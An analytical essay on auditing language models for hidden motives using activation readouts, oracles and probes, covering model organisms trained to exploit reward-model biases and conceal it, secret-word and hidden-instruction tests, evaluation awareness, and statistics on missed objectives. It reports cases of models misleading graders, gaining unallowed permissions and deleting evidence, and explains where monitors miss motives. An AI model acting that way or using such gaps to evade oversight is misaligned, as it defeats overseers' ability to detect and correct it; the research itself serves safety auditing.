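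This objection is correct, but its importance depends on what the auditor wants to know. If removing the state changes the behaviour, the auditor has learned something useful even if the state is mislabelled. The label matters when it changes the auditor's predictions. For example, a model that refuses blackmail because it believes it is being tested might behave differently in a realistic trap, while one that merely registers artificial formatting might not. Experiments can distinguish these explanations if someone finds prompts for which they predict different behaviour, such as a real request in the format of a benchmark.

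Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that the advice to treat readouts as hypotheses works best where auditors need it least. A planned rhyme is easy to test, but a hidden aim in a production model often has no independent record to check it against. They suggest putting identifying and characterising statements in separate fields and marking the characterising ones as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. A simple first test could be to edit a statement about a motive and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the statement. For a minor motive, the reconstruction will often not change even when the statement is true, because the motive contributes so little to the activation. The statement should then be labelled "unverified" rather than "false".

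### Rewarding accuracy

One remedy is to reward verbalisers for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward reduced false claims about the text when they added it briefly at the end of training, but the readouts became vague when they applied it throughout.

A verbaliser that loses reward for errors can avoid them by making vaguer statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* defines an informative account as one that is true of few activations. Anything that follows from a true statement is also true, so a true claim can be weakened without becoming false, down to "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation. "The user expresses a view" is safer than "the user thinks private firms have too much influence", and leaving out the reason for the model's agreement is safer still. The reconstruction reward favours more informative accounts, but the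 claim-flipping results suggest that its effect on details is weak.

Since that reward did not depend on claims about the model's inner state, nobody knows whether invented motives also became rarer. Assuming that they did is risky, because a readout with fewer obvious mistakes looks more trustworthy and leaves readers with fewer signs that it may be wrong.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. With both training methods he used, the reward rose, but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

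He had more success changing the target model. During its training, he added simple classifiers that had to predict chosen content, such as which words had just occurred, from the activations. This kept the content easy to read with a new probe, so he could use it to check the verbaliser's claims. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. He also tested an adversary that replaced true words in a readout with false ones, choosing the replacements that best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that false words usually cause, but the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95. A probe on the ordinarily trained model fell to 0.51, about chance.

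This method is hard to apply to motives because someone has to choose the content in advance and label it correctly during training. That is easy for words in a text but hard for a motive such as a wish to please. On words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than a probe on the ordinary model. Even for the chosen words, the probe could show only that the model stored them. When Dingeto patched the activations that held them, the model's behaviour barely changed.

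## Tests on models with concealed aims

A readout about an ordinary model's reasons is hard to check because nobody has a record of the real ones. Researchers therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a known hidden aim and test whether an auditor can find it. In Claude models that Anthropic was preparing for release, readouts have also pointed to hidden considerations that nobody planted, but the auditors had only indirect ways to confirm them.

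### A model that exploits its graders

The most thorough test uses the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues built it in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

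The model has motives at two levels: a broad aim of scoring well with reward models, and dozens of narrow habits that stem from it, such as adding chocolate to recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. When a user asks for an omelette recipe, the answer may depend on the request, the chocolate habit and the aim behind that habit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the published work on this organism. The agent questioned the organism, formed hypotheses and wrote a report on the root cause and every related behaviour it found. In different versions of the test, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the organism's training data. The NLA and the sparse autoencoder both read the layer where earlier work had located the aim. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report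 counted as successful if it established that the organism knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The agent won 12% to 15% of runs, against under 3% with other tools |
| First-stage text, including the invented documents | No benefit, because the search worked well alone |
| Data from both stages | The agent won more runs |

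The percentages come from Anthropic's summary. According to that summary, the first row matters most because, in a real audit, the data that caused the problem might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder helped agents win this game only when its training text included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both of their tools on generic text. Their sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. It did not reliably help the agents, whereas the NLA's readouts still identified the aim.

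The second row is a reason not to rely on readouts when the evidence is available as text. Agents with only the first-stage text did better than agents with all the data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later training, so when they had that data they mostly searched there. With only the first-stage text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, which made reading activations close to a distraction.

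A success rate of 12% to 15% also means that most runs fail. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one correct report with a probability of

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%,$$

compared with about 26% at a success rate of 3%. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the others. That depends partly on how often the same agent would attribute a hidden aim to an innocent model, which the win rate leaves open.

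In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA across the response and found readouts describing the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". This shows that the organism knew about the biases, but not that this knowledge influenced the recipe, since it might have learned the chocolate habit separately. The five preferences that appear only in the invented documents can distinguish these possibilities, because a model that acts on them must be using its knowledge of reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would need a similar check before calling such knowledge a motive.

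The NLA's verbaliser also started as a copy of the organism, so it may have inherited some of the organism's knowledge. This hardly matters when testing whether the organism has a hidden aim, because the copy could only have got that knowledge from the organism, but it does matter when testing whether the aim was active in a particular answer. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions reward models when the activations contain no such aim.

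### The shared aim and the separate habits

The NLAs helped agents name the shared aim but did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that agents found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the readouts mainly helped an agent connect a habit it had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias.

This is probably because each habit depends on the prompt. An agent that never asks for a recipe is unlikely to find the habit of adding chocolate in either the answers or the activations. Once it does ask, it can see the chocolate in the answer without a readout. But the aim appeared in readouts even for generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", and some of those readouts named the Oxford study. An NLA is most useful when a motive is present on almost every prompt but the model never states it.

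The choice of layer may have contributed. Readouts from the later layer often mentioned particular biases, so adding an NLA for that layer might have helped the agent find more habits. This remains a guess because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the audit around the earlier layer.

For an auditor interested in secondary motives, the number of habits found matters as much as the root cause. An auditor who knows that a model aims to please reward models knows what kind of behaviour to expect, but wouldn't learn from this that the model avoids sending people to a doctor, the habit users most need to know about.

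### Secret words and hidden instructions

Activation oracles have their own tests, which use models that conceal information. Taboo models, for example, give hints about a secret word but never output it. Karvonen and colleagues saved activations from 20 of these models while users tried to get them to reveal their words, then asked an activation oracle to name each word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

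The oracle's advantage was smaller on a test called Secret Side Constraint. The prompt contains an ordinary question and an extra instruction in base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. The model decodes and follows the instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

This test is closer than Taboo to the case of a model with both an honest motive and a concealed one, because the open question and the hidden instruction both shape the answer. The oracle could often find the hidden instruction. But the researchers had trained the model to follow that instruction, so it was presumably a strong influence, and they asked the oracle about it directly. An auditor who did not suspect a hidden instruction would first have to think of asking about one.

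In a third test, models had learned to give answers that suited a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle again did better than earlier methods for reading activations. However, oracles can be sensitive to small changes in training. One trained only on questions about instructions scored 91% with the best learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model, but 65% with the second best. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the change removed most of the oracle's advantage over chance.

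The earlier methods used agents and pipelines of up to four steps, whereas the oracle needed one question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two wordings of the question for each test and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. On one of the three tests, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't read activations but has the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

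Karvonen and colleagues call their benchmarks simplified and narrow. Ordinary training changes a model in many ways, while each of these models learned one unusual behaviour. The researchers used general conversations for 90% of the Taboo and gender models' training examples so that the secret would leave a less obvious trace. This makes the tests more realistic, but each model still has one main secret to find.

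### Reading the difference between two models

If an auditor has both a fine-tuned model and the original, subtraction can isolate what the fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* ran the same text $x$ through both models and took the difference between their activations at each token $p$:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\ \text{fine-tuned}) - h_p(x;\ \text{original}).$$

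Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's should cancel most of the topic and style, as it should when an auditor subtracts two runs of the same model. The difference should still include any motive that fine-tuning added to every activation, which an ordinary NLA's training does little to make it mention.

The researchers used four open models, with 20 Taboo versions of each, and gave them neutral requests such as a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. For each activation difference, they sampled four readouts from an NLA trained only on ordinary activations. The readouts named the secret word for most of the Taboo versions, most often at tokens before the user's message, including the words "You are a helpful assistant" and the markers around them. The request comes after those tokens, so the verbaliser can't be inferring the secret from it. Success rates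 were lower within the user's message, mostly below 30%.

The researchers also counted how often readouts for one Taboo model contained another model's secret word. Most secret words appeared much less often in other models' readouts than in their own model's. However, "book" appeared in readouts for all the models and "song" in readouts for many of them. An auditor who looked at only one model could easily mistake "book" for its secret, not knowing that the verbaliser produces the word for every model.

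#### The secret and the act of hiding it

A Taboo model has learned both a word and a rule against saying it, so the experiment is something of a test with two hidden considerations. The researchers counted mentions of the word in the readouts and, separately, terms about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret". In three of the four models, the word and the concealment terms were frequent in readouts from mostly different tokens. In the fourth, Gemma-3-12B, both appeared most often at the token "a" in the system prompt.

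The researchers suggest that when one concept dominates the difference, it may leave no room for the other in a short readout. The variance argument would predict this for a dominant and a secondary motive. But the model might instead represent the word at some tokens and the rule at others, in which case the verbaliser would be reporting each difference correctly. The pattern might also depend on the list of concealment words, which Claude wrote.

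Counting the readouts that contain both kinds of mention would help separate these explanations. Suppose 40% of readouts at the token "a" in Gemma-3-12B named the word and 40% described concealment. If the mentions were independent, 16% of readouts would contain both. A much lower figure would be evidence that one kind of mention crowds out the other.

A further experiment provides some evidence that mentions of the secret and mentions of concealment can displace each other. The researchers continued training two of the NLAs on differences between models, with a bonus for naming the secret. For words not used in this training, the Qwen2.5-7B NLA named the secret 26 percentage points more often on average, while its mentions of concealment fell by 9 points on average and by 56 at one token. In the Gemma-3-12B NLA, both kinds of mention became more common, by 4 and 9 points, so one doesn't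 always displace the other.

#### A clue that the auditor overlooked

The same work also tested NLAs on models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing agent received the output of one method and tried to describe what the fine-tuning had changed. One of these methods, the Activation Difference Lens, combines patching with steering. The table gives average grades from 1 to 5. The last column is for an agent that could question both models but had no information about their activations.

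| Bad advice about | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

On all three, the NLA did better than questions alone but worse than the Activation Difference Lens. It may have done worse because its readouts usually began with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The labels appeared in nearly every readout and the subject in only some, so the agent treated the labels as the main finding and often missed the bad advice.

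Auditors often have a language model summarise hundreds of readouts, and a summary based on frequency can leave out a minor motive that appears in only a few of them. Comparing the readouts with those from another fine-tuned model would help, because labels that appear in both sets can't explain how the two models differ.

Karvonen and colleagues had earlier used an oracle on models trained on a mix of half similar bad advice and half ordinary conversations. The oracle and the Activation Difference Lens both averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the training. A higher grade required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside the subject of its training, so there may have been little more to find.

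Subtraction works best when the two models are still similar. The original NLA became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extensive further training on code. On Llama-3.3-70B, the NLA reconstructed the Taboo versions' activations clearly worse than the original model's. A company could compare versions of its own model from before and after a training stage, but the NLA may work worst for the stages that change the model's aims most.

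### Suspicion that nobody planted

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness more closely than any other consideration that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at 50 random tokens in each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. On ten of the 16, readouts for more than 5% of transcripts mentioned a suspicion of being tested, and in seven of those ten Claude never stated such a suspicion.

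The researchers chose 5% because it is just above the 4% they found in real coding conversations. But they looked at only 50 of those conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation that barely exceeds 5% may be no different from ordinary use. The evidence is much stronger for the coding benchmark and the test of destructive actions, where the rates were at least four times as high as in the coding conversations.

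Deciding what counts as suspicion is also difficult. A grader model had to distinguish readouts that recognised a test from those that described exam-like material. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, since GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, but did not count "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The grading is consistent, but recognising a question's source may not mean believing that someone is testing the model.

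In an alignment test, a model that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave better than it otherwise would. This suspicion may not matter much in a capability test, because the right answer to a chemistry question, for example, is the same in a test as in real use.

The measure generally moved as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered Claude, or made prompts more realistic. In an earlier audit, however, they had steered Claude away from the idea of a test on nine alignment evaluations, and on six of these Claude showed almost no awareness of being tested even before steering, so only the other three could show a decline.

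The blackmail scenario was the only evaluation on which Claude stated a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the best opportunity to check the readouts against Claude's own words. The 50-token samples missed some of the suspicions Claude had stated. The researchers used the same sampling on the other evaluations, where Claude stated too few suspicions to measure how much the samples missed.

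Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time, or that its belief is 20% strong.

### Invented records

Bazzani and Mossing's invented-record test comes closer to having a known answer, without planting an aim in the model. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 impossible clerical tasks, such as looking up an unavailable identifier or citation, and kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value over 24 attempts without admitting it. An NLA then read activations from the invented passage, and a judge checked the readouts for signs that Qwen represented the information as false. Some readouts contained phrases such as "mock license records".

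The researchers knew that the records were false, so they could also measure false alarms. The judge flagged only about 1% of readouts from transcripts without a fabrication. A mention of fabrication is therefore fairly strong evidence, which few tests of hidden motives can establish. But it is evidence of what Qwen represented about the record, which Qwen could have invented to please the user, out of a habit of completing forms, or for some other reason.

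NLAs that differed only in the random choices made during training produced very different results, so Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLA designs. This is a problem for auditors, who will often have only one NLA for a model and no easy way of knowing whether it is one of the better ones.

### What auditors have found in new Claude models

Companies have begun using these methods before releasing models. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also used NLAs in that assessment and in the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

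In the Mythos Preview case with the forbidden macro, the readouts suggested that the model wrote `No_macro_used=True` to mislead a grader. The transcript came from training, where a model has something to gain from a good grade. The line could also be an honest mistake, if the model wrote it first and then used a macro without noticing. One could test the deception explanation by telling the model that nobody will grade the task and checking whether it still adds the line.

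According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Mythos Preview also found a way to gain permissions it had not been given, then removed the evidence. The readouts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocent-looking. Programmers also delete temporary files to keep a system tidy, so either motive could have led to the removal. Checking whether the model cleans up as thoroughly after permitted work would help show whether tidiness is enough to explain what it did.

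Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, extends this kind of finding beyond single cases. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs to find training episodes in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. The newsletter article *41 days* reports that such unstated reasoning occurred in about 5% of training episodes and that Anthropic called the tendency concerning.

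That 5% counts episodes in which the reasoning appeared, whether or not it changed the work. A model that reasons about a grader may check its work more carefully, or it may look for a way to appear successful. The company would need to respond differently to each, but both could appear in a readout as concern about grading.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's methods probably underestimate evaluation awareness and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out. It also objects that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims only that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

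The objection about shared assumptions also applies to audits with NLAs. In the audit of the reward-seeking organism, the verbaliser, the investigating agent and the grader were all versions of Claude. If Claude models tend to interpret strange behaviour as an attempt to fool a grader, a second Claude model will readily accept that interpretation from the first. Using another company's model as the investigator or the grader would reduce this problem, although the verbaliser works best as a copy of its target.

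### How strong the planted aims are

Most of the planted aims are much stronger than the secondary motives that auditors would find hardest to detect. The invented example of the user with an opinion about private firms gives a scale for comparison. His opinion adds 0.8 to the total push, enough to raise the probability of agreement on an evenly balanced question from 50% to 69%. A rule that raises the same probability from 50% to 99% adds

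$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6,$$

or nearly six times as much. A model trained never to say a certain word probably follows a rule of about that strength. Many planted aims are also active on almost every prompt, which gives the auditor many chances to find them.

Some model organisms combine several considerations, but these usually support each other. Concealment is part of the Taboo game, and the chocolate habit serves the aim of pleasing reward models, so finding one can lead an auditor to the other. By contrast, a user's opinion and the plausibility of the user's claim are separate reasons for the same answer. An auditor who reads that the model found the claim plausible has no particular reason to look for a motive to please the user.

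Ordinary training can produce conflicting considerations in a model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, to a mathematics problem while its calculations kept giving 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and used NLAs to investigate. Such cases can help test whether readouts can report two competing considerations at once, but here Claude wrote out both answers, so a verbaliser could pick them up from the text.

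A better organism for testing weak motives would have a preference that matters only in close decisions. Researchers could train a model to favour the user's opinion slightly, adjusting the training until it agreed with the user on about 69% of evenly balanced questions, up from 50%. They could train a second version in the same way but without the preference. An NLA would then read both versions' activations on questions they answer identically, so that the verbaliser could not infer the preference from the answer.

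The number of readouts would be manageable. If 10% of readouts mention a wish to please in the version with the preference and 5% do in the other, detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 430 independent readouts from each version. Each readout should come from a different conversation, because readouts from neighbouring tokens aren't independent. At 500 tokens per readout, the two sets would total about 430,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the number needed to read every token of one 10,000-token conversation.

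## What it proves when no hidden motive is mentioned

No one has measured how often readouts mention a weak motive, so the best guide for now is a figure for a strong one. Anthropic reported that auditing agents with an NLA, but no access to the training data, found the aim of the reward-seeking Claude model in 12% to 15% of runs. Most such audits find nothing, and a company then has to decide how much that should reassure it.

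### How far a clean audit lowers the probability

Call an audit clean if it ends with no report of a concealed objective. As an illustration, suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having such an objective, that auditors would find it 14% of the time, and that they would wrongly report one in 1% of innocent models. The 10% and the 1% are assumptions. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has a concealed objective is

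$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.86}{0.10 \times 0.86 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 8.8\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates and adds the probability after an audit that does report an objective.

| Chance of finding a real objective | Probability after a clean audit | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.8% | 25% |
| 14% | 8.8% | 61% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |

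Agents with other tools found the aim in under 3% of runs, so the NLA raised the detection rate at least fourfold. This makes a report of a hidden aim much stronger evidence that the model has one. But a clean audit is still nearly useless for ruling one out, because the higher detection rate lowers the probability of a hidden aim after such an audit by only one percentage point.

The assumed false-alarm rate hardly affects the conclusion about clean audits. If the rate were 5% instead of 1%, a clean audit would leave the probability of a hidden motive at 9.1%. But a report of a hidden motive would be far less convincing, raising the probability only to 24%.

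For a secondary motive, 14% is probably too generous, because the aim in that audit showed up even on generic prompts and the researchers already knew which layer to read. Detection rates may also differ between models. Bazzani and Mossing warn that their tests depend on what the audited model can report, when it follows hints, and when it makes things up. An auditor could plant a known objective in a copy of the audited model and measure the detection rate, although a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

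### Repeating the audit

Ten clean audits seem much more reassuring than one. If their errors were independent, they would lower the probability from 10% to 2.6%. But suppose that readouts can reveal only 20% of the objectives a model might have, and that one audit finds an objective of this kind 70% of the time. A single audit still finds 14% of all objectives. If a model has an objective, the chance that $n$ audits all miss it is

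$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.30^n.$$

More clean audits soon bring the second term close to zero but don't shrink the first. If models without a concealed objective that pass one audit also pass the rest, the probability that a model has such an objective never falls below 8.2%.

Readouts of one model are likely to share blind spots of this kind, because they come from the same verbaliser, usually from the same layer, and have the same length limit. An auditor could read every token of a thousand conversations at the later layer of the reward-seeking model and find many of its habits without learning about its aim. Reading more tokens helps when the motive appears in a few readouts that the auditor hasn't sampled, but not when the verbaliser never mentions it.

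To get new evidence, the auditor has to change whatever causes the blind spot, for example by reading another layer. A better NLA may remove some blind spots but not others. Bazzani and Mossing combined several of their improvements in one NLA, which beat the ordinary NLA on most of their tests but was no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. If the auditor wanted to know whether a hint had caused an answer, a clean result from both NLAs would therefore be little better evidence than a clean result from one.

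### When there is more than one objective

Suppose a model has two concealed objectives and auditors find each 14% of the time, independently of the other. They find both in $0.14^2$, or about 2%, of audits, exactly one in 24%, and neither in 74%. So when auditors find at least one objective, there is a 92% chance that they have missed the other.

This problem is worse when one objective is harder to find than the other. If auditors find a dominant objective half the time and a secondary one 5% of the time, and the two findings are independent, 47.5% of audits will report the dominant objective alone. The true share could be lower, because finding one objective can lead an auditor to a related one, or higher, because a prominent objective can take up space in the readouts and the auditor's time.

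Auditors often start from a strange behaviour and look for its cause, which gives them a reason to stop once they have found one. Suppose that either of two hidden motives would produce the behaviour, that nothing else would, and that each motive is present in 10% of models, independently of the other. When the auditor sees the behaviour, the probability of each motive rises to

$$\frac{0.10}{1-0.90^2} \approx 53\%.$$

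If the auditor then establishes that one motive is present, the probability of the other falls back to its original 10%, because the behaviour is no longer evidence for it. It is partly rational for the auditor to lose interest in the second motive, but ending the investigation treats that 10% as zero. The probability might well be higher than 10%, since training that gave a model one hidden motive may have given it others.

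The audit of the reward-seeking model can't show how often auditors stop too early, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly scored whether the agent identified a single root cause. Auditing a model with two unrelated objectives, and scoring each separately, would show whether finding one makes auditors less likely to find the other.

### A true account that leaves something out

In the close case involving private firms, the user's opinion makes the model agree. A readout could mention the claim's plausibility and the contrary evidence but omit the opinion. Everything in it would be true, but an auditor who assumed it was complete would calculate a 38% probability of agreement and wrongly predict that the model disagrees. An auditor with no explanation would have had to run the model to find out whether it agrees.

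The usual checks won't expose a motive that the readout omits, because they test only for the one it mentions. If the auditor makes the claim less plausible, the model agrees less often, as expected if the readout is right. The mentioned motive may also recur in readouts for neighbouring tokens, and steering with it may change the answer. Each success makes the auditor more confident in the readout.

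Explanations with better evidence behind them can also miss causes. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each strange behaviour and then explain it. They found the explanations often compelling but thought many probably missed important causes, so they scored predictions against the measured results of the edits rather than against the explanations.

A partial account also makes it easier to treat the lack of a suspicious readout as proof that the model has no hidden motive, because the auditors seem to have answered the question. Šekrst and Geld fear a regulator might do this. Audit reports could reduce the risk by listing the motives the auditors tested for and how often their method finds each one when it is present.

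### Identifying an activation and choosing between accounts

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, explains why NLA training doesn't prepare readouts for this use. It compares training and oversight to two signalling games, an idea that goes back to David Lewis. In each game, a speaker sends a message to a listener who has to act on it.

In training, the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's readout. A readout identifies an activation if it distinguishes it from other activations. In oversight, an auditor has to decide which of several accounts of the same activation is true, and a readout discriminates between those accounts if it lets the auditor decide. If the auditor wants to know whether the model tried to please the user, a readout that mentions only the topic and the claim's plausibility may identify the activation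 perfectly and still be consistent with either answer.

The paper also defines what an auditor can settle from a given source of information. Let $\pi$ be one run of the model, including its weights and input, and let $X(\pi)$ be what the auditor sees of it. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of accounts that are true of the run, then observing $x$ settles only the accounts in

$$A_X(x)=\bigcap\{A(\pi') : X(\pi')=x\}.$$

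A readout proves only what is true of every run that would have looked the same to the auditor. If models with and without a secondary motive could both produce the same readout, it doesn't settle whether the motive is present. The auditor can still estimate a probability, but only by knowing how often each kind of model produces such readouts.

#### The experiment

The paper's test with falsified claims measured both abilities. It used activations from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, taken near the end of real user conversations. Human auditors could not have judged enough cases, so the reconstructor scored each readout instead, using the cosine similarity between its reconstruction and the real activation. The test compared each original readout with up to eight alternatives, one at a time, so guessing would pick the original half the time.

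This setup favours the NLA. A human auditor never sees the real activation, and the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser, so it can decode any conventions the two share.

The reconstructor was almost perfect at identifying which activation a readout came from. It ranked the original readout above those from other conversations every time, and it matched a readout to the right one of 40 activations 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. It matched readouts containing a false claim just as well, at 94.9%. But it was poor at distinguishing the original from readouts with one false claim, ranking the original higher only 60.2% of the time. Making two or four claims false didn't steadily improve the results, which ranged from 56% to 64%.

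The reconstructor had some sensitivity to meaning. When the experimenter replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the original won 48% to 51% of comparisons. Fluent false claims were somewhat easier to reject than these replacements, although the paper had predicted they would be harder. The difference is only suggestive, with p-values between 0.048 and 0.096.

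A better way of reading the reconstructor's output might recover more information. A small trained classifier scored 0.903 at distinguishing original readouts from reworded ones, while the cosine comparison scored 0.533. But the classifier may have learned to recognise the verbaliser's style, and the paper leaves testing it on false claims for future work.

The experiment tested only one NLA. A judge found that only 48% of the rewrites meant to falsify one claim had changed the meaning, so the main result excludes the rest. All the false claims were about the conversation, so a reader could have checked them against the transcript. The tests altered claims in the readouts but never removed any, so they don't measure how much omitting a motive affects the reconstruction score. But if one false claim barely affects the score, leaving out one minor motive may well have as little effect.

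### Methods that cover different gaps

Other methods can test for motives that the readouts leave out, but each has its own way of missing them.

| Method | What it adds to readouts | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A test for one named motive, even if it accounts for little variance | Any motive without a probe |
| Question to an activation oracle | A quick test of a specific suspicion | Whether the oracle can detect that motive |
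| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, with the strength of each | Motives that have no feature |
| Counterfactual prompt | A measurement of whether a consideration changes the output | Motives that no edit removes, and causes with a backup |

Auditors who suspect a specific motive can train a probe for it on labelled examples and measure how often the probe misses new ones. Suppose the probe detects 60% of cases and gives false alarms in 5% of cases without the motive. If the motive had a 10% probability beforehand, a negative result lowers that to 4.5%. Adding a clean readout audit with the earlier rates lowers it to 3.9% if the two methods make independent errors. The probe accounts for almost all of this reduction, but it covers only the motive the auditors named.

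A probe that scores well on its own test data may still fail in an audit. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites probes that separated deceptive from honest answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, but also responded to some honest texts about deception. In a later comparison covering seven kinds of lie, detectors did worst on lies that the transcript alone couldn't reveal, which are the ones auditors would most want help detecting. Sood's probes, which beat readouts at predicting changed answers, may have relied on a simpler clue in the activation.

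Auditors can ask an oracle about a suspected motive without training a new probe. A negative answer is easier to interpret if they ask it to choose between two opposite statements, such as "the assistant wants to please the user" and "the assistant does not". The choice forces the oracle to address the motive, whereas an NLA can write about something else. StateWitness scores suspected deception similarly, by comparing the model's support for two forced answers. Auditors still need to try the question on models known to have the motive and on models known to lack it.

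On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, well-designed methods of questioning the model itself beat tools that read its activations, including oracles. Some tools that worked on their own failed when an investigating agent used them.

A sparse autoencoder gives each active feature a number, so it can record a minor consideration that a written paragraph might leave out. But its training, like an NLA's, rewards reconstructing the activation, so it may never learn a feature for a motive that accounts for little variance. If neither method finds a hidden motive, auditors shouldn't assume that the two results are independent.

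Counterfactual prompting, which means changing the prompt and running the model again, gives the most direct evidence about causes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a system called CHIVE, which costs roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

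An experimenter can calculate how often such a test will miss an effect of a given size, which nobody can yet do for a readout. If removing the user's opinion lowered the probability of agreement from 79% to 62%, a test with 30 responses per prompt, the number CHIVE used, would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level only about 30% of the time. About 120 responses to each version of the prompt would raise that to 80%. Detecting a small motive may therefore require a larger experiment, but the experimenter can collect enough responses to make a negative result as informative as needed.

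Counterfactual prompts work best when the consideration being tested is in the prompt, where the auditor can delete it. If training has given a model a general motive to please its graders, there may be no sentence to delete. The auditor can tell the model that nobody will grade its answer, but the model may still answer as if it will be graded.

### Why auditors should still read them

Readouts are useful mainly when they do mention a hidden motive. With the assumed rates, an audit of 100 models, ten of which have a concealed objective, would produce an average of 1.4 correct reports and 0.9 false ones. It would miss most of the concealed objectives, but more than half of its reports would be correct. If follow-up tests are easy to run, those reports would help auditors choose which models to test further.

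Readouts can suggest a motive, as they did when Claude began replying in Russian, whereas probes and oracle questions help only once someone has thought of the motive. Readouts are also ordinary text, so an agent can search and group them across thousands of activations to look for themes that nobody had listed in advance.

Unexpected hypotheses can also come from methods that don't use activations. CHIVE's investigator found its causes by reading responses and trying edits. Karvonen and colleagues found cases where a tool helped with a prediction, for example by revealing an association the model had memorised, but other cases where the tools misled the predictor cancelled out the gain. Readouts are probably more useful when the motive comes from training and has left no clear trace in the conversation, as in the reward-seeking model. Rewarding models for innocent-looking readouts could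 make readouts useless for finding such motives, because a model might learn to keep a motive out of them without giving it up.
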